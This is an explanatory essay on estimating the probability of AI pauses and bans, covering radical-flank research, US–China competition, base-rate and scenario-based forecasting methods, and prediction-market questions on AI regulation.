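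### Does demanding a ban help moderates?

Social scientists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable to the public.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and methods varied between participants, and then about a moderate group, described identically to everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood over delivery trucks, and some of the disruptive activists advocated violence.

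Radical methods raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, on climate change, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates, but they cut support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53.

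This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that demanding an AI ban will help moderate bills, because a ban is a radical aim and Sanders pursues it through ordinary politics. The closest match in the experiment is a group with radical aims and peaceful methods. People who read about that group rated the moderates 5.12, compared with 4.90 when the first group had moderate aims and methods. But only about 280 people read each version, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

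In *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States read invented news stories about environmental protests. In the British experiment, a violent radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American one, the moderates did not clearly gain support, but the radicals lost it. The radicals in these stories differed from the moderates in their methods, not their demands, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of demanding a ban.

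Evidence from real protests is mixed too. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked London's M25 motorway for a week. Support rose for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, but there were also signs of polarisation. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the wider protest movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests increased concern about climate change but reduced support for the protesters.

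Nobody appears to have published an experiment on radical flanks in AI. In the nearest study, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and human extinction did least to make them willing to act. The campaign may also be too small for most people to notice. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures.

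Leicht doubts that a radical flank can help in AI, because he sees no moderates who share its goals. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, moderate Democrats attacked the whole idea. Leicht expects politicians to condemn a pause because doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not against technology. His premise about moderates looks weaker now, since the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills offer moderate responses to catastrophic risk. But both bills appeared in July, two months before Sanders announced his ban, so the ban cannot have prompted them.

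Opponents can also deliberately tie moderates to radicals, a possibility that Simpson and colleagues did not test. The Blaze column acknowledges that Amodei opposes a moratorium but tells readers to distrust his plan "whatever he chooses to call it".

### What if a weak measure has to bind rivals?

A disclosure law or a liability rule can work in one country, because a company that publishes a safety report loses very little time to foreign competitors. A speed limit costs time by design. If Chinese companies keep advancing at the pace that American ones had before the limit, the American lead lasts for

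months of lead ÷ share by which the limit slows progress.

The table assumes a six-month lead and uses the rough estimates of what Amodei's waiting periods would do to current research.

| American limit | Slowdown | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 3% | 17 years |
| 90-day wait | 20% | 30 months |
| Progress at half speed | 50% | 12 months |
| Complete halt | 100% | 6 months |

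China might take longer if its companies depend on copying American methods. But a limit strict enough to change the course of AI development would still need China's agreement within a few years. Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. Amodei's plan eventually extends to authoritarian governments, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes verifiable, coordinated pacing as its central idea.

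So far, a moderate slowdown has been almost as unwelcome as a ban. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing rejected it too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. The project's plan for a delay until 2040 is milder than a permanent ban but would still need inspectors in both countries.

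Leicht fears that a coalition angry about jobs, electricity bills and technology companies could push a national pause through Congress before an election and leave the international treaty for later, by which time development might have moved abroad. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that security officials would fight a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replies that this would require a movement strong enough to win over Congress but too weak to overcome the officials. Trump's opposition makes a unilateral pause unlikely before 2029, unless a disaster changes his mind.

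A waiting period could be harder to verify between rivals than a pause on large training runs, because inspectors would have to see what researchers were asking their models to do. The United States and China would be much less likely to give each other's inspectors the access that Anthropic has given METR.

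## How can the probability of a ban be estimated?

A probability for "a ban" means little without a specific event, place and date. For "the United States enacts a pause on training above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028", only one legislature has to act, though it has to get past a hostile president. For "a global ban on frontier research is in force by 2035", many governments have to agree, pass laws and obey them. The second event is probably at most a tenth as likely as the first, even with seven more years.

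A prediction market may specify only in its detailed rules where a ban must apply. According to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, traders who bet on a moratorium win if a law suspends approvals for new AI data centres "anywhere in the United States", so a law in one state might be enough.

The date matters just as much. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved No. But in June 2026, 106 forecasters gave a 39.9% chance of American limits on computing capacity before 2050. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, its chance of happening within n years is

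1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 39.9% chance of a ban by 2050 is about 2.1% a year if it is spread evenly. That gives 5% by the end of 2028 and 19% by the end of 2035. An even spread probably overstates the chance before 2029, because Trump can veto a bill until then.

### How often bills become law

Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and about 270 of them (1.7%) became law. This base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases, could serve as a first guess at the probability that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act becomes law.

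The share of bills that become law is a poor guide to a prominent bill's chances. Members introduce many bills only to make a point, so a bill with national attention and supportive committee chairs should do better than average. The share also excludes proposals that Congress passes as part of larger bills. On the other hand, many of the bills that pass are uncontroversial, such as those naming post offices, and a ban on superintelligence is very different from these.

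The estimate also depends on what a ban is compared with. Of the state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, 12% became law. *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda*, from Can We Still Govern?, counts over twenty federal measures on prediction markets. One had taken effect, a Senate rule that binds only the Senate. Congress has overridden about 7% of regular vetoes since 1789, though every vetoed bill had already passed both chambers.

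A forecaster can adjust the base rate by working in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a feature is among bills that pass than among bills that fail. A chance of 1.7% is odds of 1 to 58. Suppose heavy national attention is five times as common among bills that pass, and firm opposition from the president is a twentieth as common. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 1 to 232, or 0.4%. Both ratios are guesses, and multiplying them assumes the features are unrelated, although a president's opposition is one reason a bill gets attention.

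If something has not happened in n years, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance of happening next year at 1 ÷ (n + 2). The result depends on the starting year, which the rule does not specify. An American ban would have a 17% chance next year if the count starts with the pause letter of 2023, but a 1.4% chance if it starts in 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

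### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. This table uses illustrative probabilities for a joint American and Chinese pause above 10²⁵ FLOP that begins with an act of Congress and is working by 2035.

| Step | Chance if the steps were unrelated | Chance if every earlier step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the pause | 10% | 10% |
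| The president signs, or Congress overrides | 20% | 70% |
| The law survives in court | 60% | 75% |
| China takes part | 10% | 40% |
| Both governments enforce it | 40% | 70% |
| **All five** | **0.05%** | **1.5%** |

The right-hand column gives the correct probabilities to multiply. If 60 senators voted for a pause, they would probably be reacting to something frightening, which would also affect the president, the judges and perhaps the Chinese leadership. Treating the steps as independent ignores this common cause and gives a result about 30 times too low.

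Links between steps can also lower the result. If Beijing thought it could win a race, an American law might make racing more attractive. If that cut China's chance in the right-hand column from 40% to 10%, the total would fall to 0.4%.

A longer list of steps also tends to produce a lower estimate, because few people are willing to assign any step a probability as high as 98%, and ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. A single chain also covers only one route. A pause could begin with a treaty or an emergency order, so a forecaster would have to estimate those routes separately and add their probabilities without counting the same outcome twice.

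### With and without a disaster

If a ban would probably need a disaster, it is clearer to treat the two cases separately:

P(ban) = P(shock) × P(ban given shock) + P(no shock) × P(ban given no shock)

Take a permanent American cap on training, enacted by 2035. Suppose that a major AI disaster has a 30% chance of happening by then, and that Congress would adopt the cap 5% of the time after a disaster and 0.2% of the time without one. The chance is

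0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0164,

or about 1.6%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the disaster. Doubling the 0.2% would raise the total only to 1.8%, whereas doubling the 5% would raise it to 3.1%. Arguments about ordinary politics therefore matter much less to the result than arguments about what Congress would do in an emergency.

*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives reasons to doubt that governments will slow AI down, including the failure to regulate social media, the economic gains from AI, political polarisation and competition with China. These reasons support a very low probability of a ban without a shock. A disaster could overcome polarisation for a while, but competition with China would continue.

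The two main inputs, the chance of a shock and the chance that a shock produces a ban, depend on what counts as a shock. A 2023 AI policy workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a head of state, cabinet member or similar official in a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face may meet that definition, but it did not lead to a vote on a ban. Under a definition this loose, shocks are fairly likely but each one has little chance of producing a ban.

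A stricter definition of the shock makes it rarer and a strong response more likely, though forecasters doubt that even then the response would be sufficient. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page of related questions, 34 people gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Forecasters also thought a pause was unlikely after a warning that harmed nobody. Metaculus' *LLM passes ARA before 2025?* concerned a test of whether a language model could copy itself and survive without human help. Its 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability if a model passed, and 1% if none did; no model passed, and no pause followed.

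One group at the 2023 workshop wrote a story in which a shock leads to a pause. In 2026, terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries. Interpol discovers the campaign, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty against training above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first, then complies to keep its access to AI chips. The group correctly predicted that GPT-5 would arrive in 2025, but assumed that China would be at least five years behind and unable to match GPT-4, which made Chinese agreement look much easier to get than it would be now.

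About 20 people attended the workshop, and five or six of them answered a typical question. Metaculus described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily change them. Participants gave a 15% chance to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and the same chance to restrictions on compute capacity by 2027. Biden's 2023 order required such reports, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not restricted compute capacity. A forecast should therefore include what presidents can do alone, and specify whether a rule must still be in force on the given date or only have been adopted by then.

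A shock could also come too late. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment* asks whether the United States and China will both recognise the danger while an agreement could still meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. A disaster in 2034 might lead to a ban by 2035, but by then the dangerous models might already exist.

### Did forecasters expect the 2026 pauses?

Forecasting platforms collect probability estimates, and the results of their past questions give some idea of how far to trust those estimates. Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting, Manifold users bet play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money. If a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens is priced at 12 cents, the implied probability is about 12%.

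Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered a pause, for safety reasons, of all training runs above a certain size before 2026. In June 2025, the forecast from 85 people was 2.5%, with a range from 1% to 5%. It was still 2.5% in November, with less than two months to go. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the forecast should have fallen below 1%, so many of the 85 had probably stopped updating. Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* thought a pause was more likely, giving the same event 12% in May 2025.

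The deadline passed without such a pause. Eight months later, OpenAI halted some of its training over safety for the first time, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, which is close to a pause on training above a certain size. The question allowed a pause of any length, so the August halt might have counted if the deadline had been a year later. Anthropic's postponement of one training run in November fits the question's wording less well.

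This is weak evidence about calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 2.5% chance happen about one time in forty, which one question can't show. Even among 40 unrelated questions at 2.5%, there is a 36% chance that every answer is No. Still, the June 2025 forecast implied a monthly risk that gave only about a 5% chance of a pause by the end of August 2026. The halt is therefore mild evidence that forecasters underestimated the chance of voluntary pauses. It is much weaker evidence that they underestimate the chance of laws, because a company can stop its own training without persuading anyone else.

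Kalshi offered a bet with terms that are much easier to meet. Under the rules in *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On 8 June 2026, the trading app Solflare showed a 13% chance of this happening before 2027, in *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's August halt appears to meet those terms. That does not by itself show the 13% estimate was wrong, since events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight.

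Expectations then rose sharply. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that traders saw a 40% chance of a pause within three weeks.

Two forecasting questions about stronger commitments both resolved No. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* asked whether three or more frontier laboratories would jointly commit to constrain their models' capabilities, and Metaculus once gave this a 10% chance. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions* concerned limits on large training runs by January 2025. Kalshi says its markets are accurate, citing its own research that events priced at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). That result does not establish that prices are accurate for unlikely events, such as those priced at 2%.

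### What forecasters expect from governments

Several forecasting questions about American AI law could resolve "yes" on measures far milder than a ban. An order from the president alone could satisfy Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* requires a law, but that law could forbid the creation or release of specific systems, limit how developers train them, or restrict their use. The Kalshi market described in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* would count a law against using language models for a particular purpose. A ban on AI companions for children might satisfy either the Polymarket or the Kalshi question without restricting frontier training.

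RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was stricter. It excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on intimate images, because it deals with published content and does not regulate AI systems or their development. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) is closer to level 3. That forecast dates from August 2025, before the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

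International questions vary just as widely in what they require. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) includes treaties that only monitor development. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is nearly identical but only requires the two countries to sign. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is the most demanding, requiring a binding halt with real enforcement, adopted either by all the major powers or by a coalition that threatens to act against those outside it.

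| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI safety law or executive order | End of 2026 | 21% | 820 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| US law restricting AI systems, training or use | End of 2026 | 28% | Not given | May 2026 | Polymarket |
| Similar US law | 1 January 2027 | 32% | Not given | March 2026 | Solflare |
| Formal US veto over frontier releases | Before 2028 | 10% | 72 | August 2025 | Metaculus |
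| US government control of an AI company or project | Before 2029 | 23% | 111 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| US–China treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 5% | 110 | 2026 | Metaculus |
| US and China party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | 17% / 26% / 36% | 22 | August 2025 | Metaculus |
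| US and China sign such a treaty | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | 35% / 59% / 71% | 19 | January 2025 | Metaculus |
| International pause on large training runs in effect | 1 January 2028 | 5% | Not given | January 2025 | Manifold |
| Enforced international moratorium | End of 2033 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 | Manifold |

The two treaty questions with three deadlines show how unreliable small groups of forecasters can be. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, so the probabilities for signing should be somewhat higher, but they are about twice as high. The seven months between the forecasts may explain part of the gap, but with about 20 people on each question, a few optimists could account for much of it.

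The 23% for a moratorium is hard to believe for a similar reason. It is almost as high as the 26% for a treaty that might only monitor AI, and the treaty has a slightly later deadline. Both figures could be right, since a moratorium could exist without a treaty or without China, but only if governments are nearly as likely to stop frontier development as to agree to monitor it. Bets by nine traders using play money are weak evidence for that.

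Real-money prices can be fragile too. Orrery's *The market moved* shows the Polymarket estimate for a federal AI safety bill falling seven points in a day, to 23%, on $151.51 of trading. Prices for unlikely events can also stay too high for years. If a bet on a ban costs 5 cents but is worth 1 cent, a trader can bet against the ban for 95 cents and collect a dollar when the market closes if no ban has happened. The profit is about 5%, which won't attract traders if a savings account would pay more over the same several years.

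None of these numbers is a forecast of a complete ban. The most useful are the 9% and 5% probabilities of limits agreed with China, because more than 100 people contributed to each. A global research ban would need a much stronger agreement, so its probability should be far lower than either.

### Estimates for each level

The following ranges are judgements that combine the four methods. Each is the chance that a nationwide measure at that level passes Congress and becomes law, whether or not courts later strike it down. The ranges for levels 1 and 2 would be close to 100% if state laws counted.

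| Level | By end of 2028 | By end of 2035 | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | 25–45% | 60–85% | A deal between Democrats and the president over state laws |
| 2. Testing and audit | 15–35% | 50–75% | The same deal, and how much access auditors get |
| 3. Licensing or blocking power | 5–15% | 25–50% | Whether a president accepts it as national security policy |
| 4. Waiting periods | 1–5% | 8–20% | How far AI speeds up AI research |
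| 5. Pause above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1–3% | 5–15% | A disaster that people blame on frontier training |
| 6. Prohibition of superintelligence | 0.5–2% | 4–11% | A disaster, and a definition that spares current products |
| 6. Permanent cap at or below 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.1–0.6% | 1–4% | A disaster, and China's willingness to join |
| 7. Complete ban | Below 0.1% | 0.2–1% | A disaster that turns Congress against research itself |

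The ranges for levels 1 to 4 are based mainly on which bills have bipartisan support and what the president has said. Metaculus' 10% forecast for a formal veto is the main outside check on the level 3 range. The events of June 2026 have made a veto more plausible since that forecast, but they also showed the administration that it could delay models without a new law.

For the stricter levels, the 2035 figures come from the scenario formula, with a 30% chance of a major disaster by then.

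| Level | Chance after a disaster | Chance without one | Total by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Pause | 15–40% | 1–4% | 5–15% |
| 6. Prohibition of superintelligence | 10–30% | 1–3% | 4–11% |
| 6. Permanent cap | 3–12% | 0.2–1% | 1–4% |
| 7. Complete ban | 0.5–3% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.2–1% |

The chances of action after a disaster are the least reliable numbers here. They are much lower for a complete ban than for a pause because earlier shocks led to tighter rules or temporary halts more often than to permanent prohibitions. If a disaster is half as likely as assumed, the figure for a complete ban roughly halves. The figures for 2028 assume a 10% chance of a disaster and lower chances of action after one, since Trump would have to change his mind or Congress would have to override his veto. For a pause, they combine a 10–25% chance if there is a disaster with a 0.1–0.5% chance if there isn't.

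The ranges must also be consistent with each other, because a measure can't be more probable than one it entails. A complete ban forbids everything that a permanent cap forbids, so it can't be more probable than the cap. A cap at or below 10²⁵ FLOP also stops all training above that threshold, so it can't be more probable than a pause, if "pause" includes halts that never end. This rule doesn't show whether a pause or a prohibition of superintelligence is more probable, because a country could adopt either without the other. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains both, so it can't be more likely to pass than the less probable of the two. The 0.4% from the adjusted base rate is within that limit.

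A global research ban in force by 2035 would be even less likely. The American ban would have to survive in court, China and other capable countries would have to join, and officials would have to detect small experiments. If there were a 5–25% chance of all this happening once Congress had enacted a complete ban, the overall probability of a global ban would be 0.01–0.25%.
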